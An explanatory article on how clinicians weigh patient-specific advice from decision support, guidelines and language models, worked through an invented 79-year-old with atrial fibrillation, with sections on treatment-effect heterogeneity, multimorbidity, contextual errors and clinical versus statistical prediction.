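# Clinical judgement when AI gives patient-specific medical advice

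## Decision support, clinical guidelines and language models

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for a decision about a particular patient. US law has its own definition, which helps determine which of this software counts as a medical device. For decades, such software mostly applied fixed rules, many of them taken from clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for a type of patient, based on a review of evidence and a panel's judgement. Since late 2022, clinicians have also had language models, AI systems trained on text that can write a response to a free-text question or patient record. A doctor can now describe a patient in one paragraph and receive several paragraphs of advice about that patient, and then has to decide what to do with the advice.

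An invented patient makes the differences easier to see. Mr Hollis is 79, weighs 72 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower his risk of stroke but raise his risk of bleeding. He also has chronic kidney disease, and his blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is 1.6 mg/dL. Three weeks ago he fell in his kitchen and bruised a hip. He lives alone and, above all, wants to keep doing so. His doctor has to decide whether to offer him an anticoagulant and, if so, which one and at what dose.

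### An alert, a score and a consultation

Since the fall Mr Hollis has been taking ibuprofen for his hip. When his doctor enters a prescription for apixaban, a common anticoagulant, the prescribing software compares the new drug with his medication list, finds the pair in a table of interactions and opens a drug-interaction alert, which warns that the combination makes bleeding more likely. The alert appears whether or not the doctor wanted advice, and it would look the same if Mr Hollis planned to stop the ibuprofen on Friday.

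A risk score adds up points for a patient's risk factors. CHA2DS2-VASc, the usual score for stroke in atrial fibrillation, gives two points each for an age of 75 or over and an earlier stroke, and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, disease of the arteries, an age of 65 to 74, and female sex. Mr Hollis scores two, both for his age. The score does not account for his kidneys or his fall. Newer scores come from machine learning on large numbers of patient records, but they still give the clinician a number or a category.

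In a free-text consultation, the doctor types the patient's whole story into a language model, including living arrangements, and asks what to do. The answer may weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, propose a drug and a dose, and point out the ibuprofen. Unlike an alert or a score, the model can take in anything she can put into words. However, its advice doesn't come from a written rule that she could inspect.

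### How a guideline comes about

To write a guideline, a medical society or public agency convenes a panel, usually of specialists, generalists and experts in research methods, and sometimes patients. The panel first frames its questions in a standard form that specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes. Reviewers then search for every relevant trial and pool the results where the trials are similar enough. For stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation, Hart, Pearce and Aguilar did this in 2007 with six trials, totalling 2,900 participants, that compared warfarin, an older anticoagulant, with placebo or no treatment. Warfarin lowered the rate of stroke by 64%. To turn such a result into a recommendation, the panel has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke, judge how much each matters to patients, consider cost, and agree on wording that clinicians can act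 on.

Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the advice. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers mark it down for flaws in conduct, conflicting results, participants unlike the patients in question, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished. Evidence from observational studies generally starts at low and can move up, for instance when the effect is very large.

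The panel then settles the strength of the recommendation:

- A **strong** recommendation means that the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms (or the reverse) for nearly all the patients it covers. Almost everyone who understood the facts would choose the same way. The usual wording is "we recommend".
- A **conditional** recommendation, which some panels call weak, means that the balance is closer or less certain, or turns on what the patient values. Most informed patients would accept the treatment, but a good many would decline, and the clinician has to find out which sort of patient this one is. The usual wording is "we suggest".

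The 2018 guideline on atrial fibrillation from the American College of Chest Physicians uses both wordings. The panel "recommends" an anticoagulant for men with two or more points on CHA2DS2-VASc, and "suggests" one for patients with a single risk factor other than sex. Mr Hollis has two points, so the recommendation covers him. But a panel writes for a type of patient, and he may differ from that type in ways that matter.

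High-certainty evidence often leads to a strong recommendation, but if it shows that benefit and harm nearly cancel out, it supports only a conditional one. In July, OpenEvidence (2026), a company whose medical search tool is popular with US clinicians, announced a feature that applies GRADE to the published evidence behind each answer and displays the result. A high grade indicates that the studies are sound, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether a panel would recommend the treatment, or how strongly.

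### From MYCIN to the electronic record

At Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built an early program for diagnosing individual patients with sudden abdominal pain. It stored how often past patients with each diagnosis, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer, had shown each symptom. For a new patient, it multiplied how common each diagnosis was by the frequency of each of the patient's findings under that diagnosis, then scaled the products so that they added up to one. This is Bayes' theorem, with the simplifying assumption that the findings are independent of one another within each diagnosis. De Dombal and colleagues reported in 1972 that the program had reached the right diagnosis in 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician on each case.

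MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised on severe infections. It used several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists, rather than a table of past patients, and each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. The doctor typed in answers to a series of questions, and the program could list the rules behind its advice. In a test published in 1979, eight infection specialists judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had produced each plan. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists, but MYCIN never went into routine use.

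Part of the trouble was that doctors had to stop work and type in facts that were already in the paper notes. Electronic records removed that step, since software could check each prescription or test result as it arrived, and alerts became the usual form of decision support. The United States adopted electronic records late, but then quickly. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026), who work on health technology statistics for the US government, report that the share of hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 99% in 2024. Among physicians, the share rose from 17% in 2008 to 91% in 2024.

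After patient data moved into electronic records, risk scores did too. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. "Predictive AI" here means statistics or machine learning that sorts individual patients into classes or gives them a risk score, which makes it more like the Leeds program than a chatbot.

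### How a language model arrives at advice

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. When the doctor submits Mr Hollis's case, the software combines her question, whatever part of the record it has, and the tool maker's standing instructions into one long text. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate long intermediate working in the same way, and some can use a calculator or a search engine as they do so.

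Language models usually produce text that is both plausible and correct, but they sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods, known as "hallucinations". Beltrani, Giannini and colleagues (2026) treat these as a primary safety risk in *Novelty to necessity*, a review for physicians.

The main remedy on offer is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software uses the question to search a chosen library and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The answer can then cite them. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* that the maker can keep answers current by adding documents to the library, without retraining the model. OpenEvidence works this way, with agreements that cover sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the American College of Cardiology. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) explain in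 *OpenEvidence*, their review for librarians, that a user can type a question or a patient's details and get an answer with references.

Retrieval gives the doctor passages to check, but it is less clear that it gives her better answers, since the search can miss the right passage and the model can misstate one that was found. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* covers a 2026 study in which general models did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate, an established medical reference that now has an AI tool. OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated" and objected, among other things, that the researchers had not released their set of real clinicians' questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style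 questions. Their own blinded evaluation used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

Mr Hollis scores two points on CHA2DS2-VASc every time, but a language model may give him different advice from one run to the next. The dose of apixaban shows why. The US label halves the usual 5 mg dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, or a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Mr Hollis meets only the creatinine condition, so his label dose is 5 mg, though he will also meet the age condition when he turns 80 on his next birthday. He therefore closely resembles patients who get 2.5 mg. If, to use invented numbers, the model gives "5" a probability of 80% and "2.5" a probability of 20%, software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print the lower dose in about one run out of five.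 The rest of the answer, including the reasons, will then build on that dose.

A developer can set the software to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of this chance variation. The answer may still change if the doctor words the question differently or leaves out the patient's weight, if the search returns different passages, or if the company has replaced the model. Beltrani and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to record the model and the prompt, and to validate a tool again after each update.

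### How many clinicians use these tools

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the headline figure of 81% covers "any awareness or use" of AI among US physicians in January and early February 2026. It combines the 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. Many of these applications draft notes or discharge papers and give no advice about care. For purposes closer to decision support, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care (13% in 2024) and 17% used it to help with diagnosis (12% in 2024). Use has probably risen since then. In November, Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reported a new survey in which use had surged over the year, including for clinical decisions.

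In international figures, clinicians use **general chatbots** more than tools made for clinicians. Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 for its *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. It found that 49% used AI for work. Of those users, 56% turned to general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, and 34% to tools made for clinicians, up from 22% a year before. These shares are roughly 27% and 17% of all respondents. Elsevier sells a clinical tool itself, so its enthusiasm for the growth of that category calls for some caution, but smaller European studies show the same order. In a British Society for Rheumatology survey, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 45% of 173 respondents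 used ChatGPT and 2% used an AI-based decision support system. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. The trainees usually used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference, mostly on personal devices and without a paid subscription.

**Medical search tools** are most established in the United States, where OpenEvidence is free to verified clinicians. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a *JAMA* study summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians in the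 data were physicians. The others included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but logs of actual use are better evidence of scale than survey recollections.

Bagla and colleagues observed the American preference in a survey at an Atlanta hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital had endorsed no AI tool. Of the 54 hospital clinicians who replied, 28 named OpenEvidence as their platform and four named ChatGPT. Respondents could name only one platform, so anyone who used both would be counted once. Most users said they used AI no more than a quarter of the time for any given task.

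**Tools built into the record** are the hardest to count. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in the record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, but these figures cover drafting and summarising as well as advice. For decision support alone, Black Book Research's *Black Book Poll Finds AI Has Entered the EHR* (2026) reports that 16% of 507 managers and other respondents had deployed an AI-assisted version. That figure comes from a market-research firm's press release and is a rough guide at best.

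The distinction between chatbots and record tools is also becoming less clear. In September 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic, a widely used electronic record system. With such a connection, Mr Hollis's doctor might no longer have to type in his creatinine, but his wish to go on living alone would reach the model only if somebody had written it down.

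## Judging how well a guideline fits one patient

The College of Chest Physicians' recommendation of an anticoagulant covers Mr Hollis. To find out whether it also suits him, his doctor can work through four checks:

1. Would he have been in the trials behind the recommendation?
2. How likely is he to have a stroke without treatment?
3. Do his other conditions change how much the drug would help or harm him?
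4. Would anything in his life make the plan unworkable?

Researchers know much more about some of these factors than others. The effect of a patient's starting risk can largely be calculated, but almost nobody has measured the effect of living alone.

### Whether the patient would have been in the trials

Investigators set eligibility rules to protect participants and get a clear result, but these rules tend to exclude old or ill people. According to *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines recommendations about primary cardiovascular disease prevention*, trials have generally excluded older people, and those included are fitter than most others their age. Trials also often omit outcomes that matter a lot to older people, such as living independently. Mr Hollis's doctor can therefore learn a lot about strokes from a well-run trial without learning anything about whether Mr Hollis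 would stay in his own home.

The main trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation is ARISTOTLE, in which Granger and colleagues (2011) compared the drug with warfarin in 18,201 patients. They excluded anyone with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL or an estimated creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood) below 25 mL a minute. Mr Hollis has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL and, by the usual formula, a clearance of about 38 mL a minute, so his kidney function would not have excluded him from the trial.

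However, ARISTOTLE compared two anticoagulants. The evidence that an anticoagulant is better than nothing comes mainly from the older warfarin trials, and it is less clear that those apply to him. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, noted two caveats in the atrial fibrillation guideline of the time: the trial participants were younger than the average patient, and the investigators had excluded people at high risk of bleeding. They might well have excluded a man of 79 with kidney disease who takes ibuprofen.

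Even so, a drug that stops clots forming in a 70-year-old's heart very probably does the same at 79. Whether the trial's result applies to him depends on why the investigators excluded people like him. If they did so because such patients couldn't easily travel to follow-up visits, the result probably applies to him. If they expected the drug to harm such patients, the doctor has to estimate that harm from other evidence.

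### Baseline risk

Baseline risk is the chance that a patient will have the bad outcome without the treatment. An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose a drug cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack by a quarter and seriously harms 2 in every 100 people who take it.

Suppose a woman has a 20% baseline risk of a heart attack, which a drug lowers to 15%, and a man has a 4% baseline risk, which it lowers to 3%. The relative risk reduction is 25% for both, but the absolute risk reduction, the drop in percentage points, is 5 for her and 1 for him. Treating 100 people like her therefore prevents 5 heart attacks, and treating 100 people like him prevents 1. If the drug also causes a harm as bad as a heart attack in 2 of every 100 people treated, it prevents 3 more events than it causes among 100 people like her, but causes 1 more than it prevents among 100 people like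 him.

In general:

net benefit = (baseline risk × relative risk reduction) − risk of harm

Setting the net benefit to zero gives the baseline risk at which the drug breaks even, here 2% ÷ 0.25 = 8%. Below 8%, the drug does more harm than good. (A patient who dreaded heart attacks more than the harm would have a lower threshold.)

The same thing happens with warfarin, a real anticoagulant. In the trials that Hart, Pearce and Aguilar pooled, it prevented about 2.7 strokes a year per 100 patients who had never had a stroke, and about 8.4 per 100 who had. The relative reductions were similar, but patients with an earlier stroke started with a much higher risk. Mr Hollis has never had a stroke, so the smaller figure is the better guide to his benefit.

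The invented example is simpler than his case because it assumes that the risk of harm is the same for everybody. Age and kidney disease make strokes more likely in atrial fibrillation, but they also make bleeding more likely, so his doctor can't decide on treatment from a higher risk of stroke alone.

### Heterogeneity of treatment effect

Heterogeneity of treatment effect is variation between patients in how much the same treatment helps or harms them. Whether it shows up depends on the scale used to measure the effect. The invented drug had the same relative effect on both patients, but its absolute effect was five times as large for the first.

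Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) give the main guidance on how to look for such variation in trials in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, which a panel of 16 experts, including a patient advocate, helped to develop. They treat the absolute scale as the one that matters for decisions. They define variation as clinically important when the absolute effect differs enough between patients to move some of them across a decision threshold, such as the 8% above.

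To look for variation, most trial reports instead split the participants by one characteristic at a time, for instance men against women and then old against young, and compare the relative effect in the two groups. This can mislead. Suppose the same invented drug is tested in a trial with three risk factors: smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. Half of the participants have each factor, the factors occur independently, and each doubles the risk of a heart attack. Someone with none has a baseline risk of 4%.

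| Risk factors | Share of participants | Baseline risk | Heart attacks prevented per 100 | Net benefit per 100, after 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 4% | 1 | −1 |
| One | 3 in 8 | 8% | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 16% | 4 | +2 |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 32% | 8 | +6 |

Overall, the participants have a net benefit of about 1.4 events per 100, and the investigators report a success. They then compare non-smokers, whose average baseline risk is 9% and net benefit 0.25 per 100, with smokers, whose average baseline risk is 18% and net benefit 2.5 per 100. Splitting by diabetes or by blood pressure gives the same figures. Every subgroup in the report appears to benefit, yet one participant in eight is worse off with the drug and another three in eight are neither better nor worse off. A test for differences in relative effect would find no difference, because the relative reduction is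 25% in every row.

Real risk factors are less independent than these. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applies the PATH approach to a large stroke trial, points out that risk factors often cluster in the same patients. As a result, more people fall in the top and bottom rows of a table like this one.

Chance also makes subgroup results unreliable. A trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between two halves of its participants, so investigators miss real differences. They also find false ones, because someone who runs twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level will probably get at least one "significant" result by luck. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin after a suspected heart attack, demonstrated the problem by splitting its 17,187 patients by star sign. Aspirin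 clearly saved lives overall, but seemed to do slight harm to Geminis and Libras.

Kent and colleagues recommend risk modelling instead. The analyst calculates each participant's risk of the outcome using a formula that combines many characteristics, preferably one that other researchers have already tested elsewhere. She then sorts participants into bands of predicted risk and compares treated with untreated people within each band. In the table above, this would separate the rows that the subgroup analysis mixed together.

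The RITA-3 trial compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with unstable angina or a smaller type of heart attack. Over five years, early invasive treatment did not help prevent death or another heart attack in the half of patients at lowest risk. The eighth at highest risk, who had these events about eight times as often as the lowest-risk quarter, benefited a great deal. The trial's average result fit only the second-highest-risk quarter well. The analysts estimated risk with a formula built from the trial's own data, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, though the formula needed only facts that a doctor would have to hand, such as age, diabetes and heart rate.

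In effect modelling, the analyst also lets the relative effect vary with each patient's characteristics. This can help a great deal when a real biological difference exists. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a paper on critical care trials, gives the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that doctors choose based on whether the tumour carries the protein HER2. But an analyst who tests many characteristics will tend to find differences that aren't there, and Kent and colleagues expect highly credible differences to be rare in trials of ordinary size.

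Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, examined how researchers had applied this advice. They found 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement and used such models. Risk models met the review's criteria for credibility 87% of the time, and effect models 32%. For the effect models, researchers had tested a median of 17 characteristics, and they checked predictions on outside data in only 10 of the 41 analyses. In 24 of the 65 reports, Selby and colleagues judged the variation both credible and large enough to change what a doctor should recommend. Kent is also a co-author of this review, and Selby and colleagues acknowledge that its criteria favour risk models almost by design. Still, 24 reports is a small number for four and a half years, given how many trials are published in that time.

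Guideline panels already use a rough form of risk modelling when they set a threshold on a score. The two-point threshold for anticoagulants works like the 8% line, but the score is coarse. A man of 66 with high blood pressure scores two, the same as Mr Hollis.

### Other conditions

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but most older patients have multimorbidity, meaning two or more chronic conditions at once. Boyd and colleagues report that in 1999, 48% of Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had at least three chronic conditions and 21% had five or more.

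To see what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline, they invented a 79-year-old woman, the same age as Mr Hollis, with moderate osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They combined the recommendations into one plan. Where they had a choice, they picked generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and the lowest risk of side effects, so the plan burdened the patient about as little as the guidelines allowed.

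She ended up with 12 medications in 19 daily doses, taken at five times of day, plus a weekly tablet for her bones. The drugs would have cost her $406 a month without insurance. She also had 14 non-drug tasks, including diet and exercise. Some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, which the diabetes guideline warned against for some patients with advanced nerve damage in the feet. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* describes two more conflicts in the same plan. Anti-inflammatory drugs for her joints could raise her blood pressure, and a common blood pressure drug could raise her blood sugar.

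Boyd and colleagues also examined nine guidelines, including the ones for her conditions, to see how far the panels had considered such patients. Four addressed older people with several conditions. Only the diabetes guideline compared how long a treatment takes to work with how long the patient is likely to live. None discussed the burden of the whole plan on the patient or her caregivers.

Life expectancy alone can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, the drug was worth taking for the patient with a 20% risk over ten years. Suppose she also has advanced heart failure and will probably live for three years. If her risk builds up evenly, it is only about 6% over that time, and the drug prevents 1.5 heart attacks per 100 people like her. If the harm usually comes in the first few months, it still affects 2 in 100, so the drug is no longer worth taking.

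The study by Boyd and colleagues was a paper exercise with one hypothetical patient, and it did not show that real patients fare worse when their doctors follow several guidelines at once. But other researchers confirmed the gap in the guidelines themselves. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* analysed 16 guidelines from 2004 to 2009. Fifteen had specific advice for patients with one additional condition, three for patients with two, and one for patients with more than two. Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011) reached much the same conclusion in *Current Guidelines Have Limited Applicability to Patients with Comorbid Conditions*.

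Panels cannot close the gap by writing a guideline for every combination of diseases. Boyd and colleagues began with a list of 15 common chronic diseases, from which five can be chosen in 3,003 ways. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, set up a working group on the problem in 2013, with Boyd as its first chair. The group's ten-year report, *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline-driven phenomenon?*, describes the main difficulty as finding advice that is useful in practice without getting lost in thousands of combinations. By then, several guidelines dealt specifically with multimorbidity.

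The best known is probably *Multimorbidity*, a 2016 guideline on the patient's treatment as a whole from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service in England. NICE warns clinicians that the evidence behind its single-disease guidance often comes from people without multimorbidity who take fewer medicines, and advises them to look for treatments the patient could stop. For a drug like the weekly bone tablet in Boyd's plan, NICE suggests discussing whether to stop after three years, because the evidence does not consistently show a benefit from continuing.

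The newer guidance lets a doctor trim a plan like that one and gives a method for doing so, but it is much less certain whether patients do better as a result. In *Management of multimorbidity using a patient-centred care model*, Salisbury and colleagues (2018) randomised 33 general practices in England and Scotland to usual care or to regular reviews of the whole patient. The 1,546 participants had at least three types of chronic condition. After 15 months, patients in the review group were happier with their care than patients receiving usual care, but their quality of life was no better.

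Mr Hollis's heart, kidney and hip conditions need to be considered together. The ibuprofen he takes for his hip adds to his risk of bleeding and can damage his kidneys, which help to clear apixaban from the body. Replacing the ibuprofen would change the balance of benefit and harm before his doctor had decided anything about his heart.

### Circumstances that make a plan fail

Contextual factors are circumstances in a patient's life, such as cost, work or caring duties, that change which care is right. They can make a plan fail even when it is right for the disease. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because he can't afford his insulin. A doctor who doesn't know this may raise the dose. Researchers call this kind of mistake a contextual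 error. Such errors rarely show in the medical record, where a higher dose for high blood sugar looks like good care.

Saul Weiner and his colleagues first measured these errors on a large scale in a 2010 *Annals of Internal Medicine* study, in which they sent actors to doctors as patients. The actors made 400 visits in Chicago and Milwaukee. Each actor followed a script and had a false identity with medical records and insurance details (Medical Xpress, 2010). The 111 doctors, all specialists in internal medicine, had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors.

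In every visit the actor dropped two hints, one of a medical complication and one of a difficulty in the patient's life. If the doctor asked about a hint, the answer depended on the version of the script: it could reveal a medical complication, a contextual one, both or neither. The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Their plans contained errors in:

- 27% of visits with no real complication
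- 62% of visits with a medical complication
- 78% of visits with a contextual complication
- 91% of visits with both

Doctors usually had to ask in order to reach a correct plan, but some heard the answer and did not act on it. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* reports that doctors who overlooked the contextual hints were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 a visit.

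These error rates don't describe ordinary practice, because the researchers used only four scenarios and wrote a trap into every visit. In their 2020 study, real patients carried audio recorders into 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians at six medical centres for US veterans. Trained coders listened for signs of trouble, such as missed appointments or worsening blood sugar, and for how the clinician responded. One clinician asked why a patient's blood sugar had risen and learned that thieves had twice taken his medicines from the entrance to his building. The clinician had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and the patient's blood sugar came down.

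Clinicians' plans initially dealt with 67% of the contextual factors that came up, and with 72% after the researchers began giving them regular feedback. These figures are far higher than the results with actors, but they cover only factors that somebody mentioned. Over the whole study, clinicians asked about 55% of the signs of trouble. When they didn't ask and the patient didn't volunteer an explanation, any factor behind the sign wasn't counted.

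The original problem had improved four to six months later in 73% of cases where the plan dealt with the contextual factor, compared with 46% where it did not. Attention to context may well have caused the difference, but clinicians may also find it easier to plan for problems that were easier to solve anyway.

A randomised trial, *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), had a less encouraging result. Before a visit, patients answered questions about difficulties in their lives, mostly with a research assistant's help. For a random group of visits, the record software showed the clinician these answers and signs of trouble from the patient's record, and sometimes added an alert. Clinicians with this information asked about 59.4% of the signs of trouble, compared with 50.2% without it, and their plans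 dealt with 57.7% of the contextual factors, compared with 50.1%.

However, the patients' problems did not improve more often with the software. In the raw figures, 42.6% improved with it and 48.5% without it. The main analysis found no effect of the software, but it adjusted for whether the plan had dealt with the factor, so it could not have detected gains that came through better plans. The raw figures show no sign of such gains either. Prompting clinicians about context changes what they do, but no randomised trial has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

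Mr Hollis's fall is a sign of trouble, and his doctor should ask how it happened. She should also ask how he manages his pills. Patients take apixaban twice a day, and since he lives alone, nobody would notice if he kept forgetting the evening dose. If he forgets it, a once-daily anticoagulant might protect him better.

### The case for keeping to the guideline

All four checks can lead a doctor to make exceptions, sometimes for bad reasons. Wennberg and Gittelsohn compared neighbouring parts of Vermont in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973) and found that surgeons removed tonsils at a rate of 13 per 10,000 people in one area and 151 in another. The children's tonsils did not differ enough to explain this gap. It came largely from local habit, though each surgeon presumably believed that he was judging each child individually.

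Guidelines can reduce variation of this kind. Grimshaw and Russell (1993), in *Effect of clinical guidelines on medical practice*, reviewed 59 rigorous evaluations and found that care improved significantly in all but four. Only 11 of the evaluations measured patient outcomes, which improved in nine. Journals are more likely to publish successes, so the true success rate is probably lower, but it is hard to dispute that guidelines tend to improve care.

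A good guideline also leaves room for exceptions. Even in 2005, the diabetes guideline that Boyd and colleagues examined allowed looser control of blood sugar in older people and those with a limited life expectancy. A doctor who relaxes the target for a frail patient of 88 is following that guideline. Many other responses to a patient's circumstances also stay within guidelines. The clinician who rerouted the stolen medicines, for example, was making sure that the patient got the standard treatment.

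A doctor who wants to tailor treatment often has little information to base it on. In an ordinary trial each participant gets one treatment or the other, so nobody can observe what the alternative would have done for that person. As Kent and colleagues concede, an individual patient doesn't even have a single true risk, because the estimate depends on which characteristics go into the formula. Unless there is strong evidence that a drug works differently in people like Mr Hollis, the trial's relative effect is usually the best estimate for him, and his doctor should adjust for his baseline risk, his bleeding risk and his life expectancy. A feeling that he is different is weak evidence, although it may be a good reason to look for more. Whether clinicians' exceptions improve results is a separate question, with its own evidence.

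His fall shows how an obvious exception to a guideline can be wrong. Many doctors would hesitate to give an anticoagulant to a man who has just fallen, in case he falls again, hits his head and bleeds inside his skull. In *Choosing antithrombotic therapy for elderly patients with atrial fibrillation who are at risk for falls*, Man-Son-Hing and colleagues (1999) used a model to estimate that a patient on warfarin would have to fall about 295 times in a year before the danger of such bleeding outweighed the protection against stroke. They used average risks for older patients, so the number isn't a safe guide for a man with poor kidneys who takes ibuprofen, but he has fallen only once, which is far below it.

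## Deciding when to depart from a rule

After all four checks, the doctor may still feel that Mr Hollis is an exception to the guideline. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how far to trust such feelings, mostly by comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, set out the question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in her head. In statistical prediction, she puts them into a formula, usually with weights taken from past cases, and accepts the result. Meehl was asking only how to combine the facts, so a clinician's impression of a patient can go into a formula too, as long as she records it as a number.

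Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgement, on outcomes ranging from success at college to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 such studies. They describe one, by Leli and Filskov, that bears on overrides, meaning decisions not to follow a recommendation from a rule or a system. A formula for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from test results was right for 83% of a new group of patients. Experienced clinicians with the same test results were right for 58%. When they were also shown the formula's answer and left free to ignore it, experienced clinicians were right for 75%. The formula helped them a great deal, but they would have done better still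 by always following it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known count, pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formula did better in 63 of these studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no real difference. Because that last group is nearly half the total, "formulas beat doctors" is too strong a summary, but a clinician who expects to beat a good formula has very little evidence to support her.

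Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each test scale, then used those weights as a model of that clinician to judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only information that its clinician already used, but it gave the same answer to the same facts every time.

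In newer medical comparisons, models also mostly predict better than clinicians, though less uniformly. *Predictive Models for Neonatal Follow-Up Serum Bilirubin* (2020) compared models' predictions of a newborn's next bilirubin level, the blood measure of jaundice, with 210 predictions by hospital staff. The staff were off by 1.38 mg/dL on average, an ordinary linear regression by 1.19 and the best machine-learning model by 1.01. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it.

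Some comparisons between doctors and scores are also unequal because each has different information. In *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* (2023), a score that included laboratory results predicted deaths among emergency patients in Iran better than senior trainees did. The trainees had not seen those results, but they did have the patient's history and appearance, which the score left out.

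A formula can beat clinicians and still be too weak to act on. Critics make this case about models that predict suicide, as *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) explains. Most patients the models class as high-risk will never die by suicide, and most suicides occur among patients classed as lower-risk. Some guidelines therefore tell clinicians to do a full psychosocial assessment instead. That is good advice for finding out what a patient needs, but it improves suicide prediction only if clinicians predict better than the models, and the critics' two objections don't establish that.

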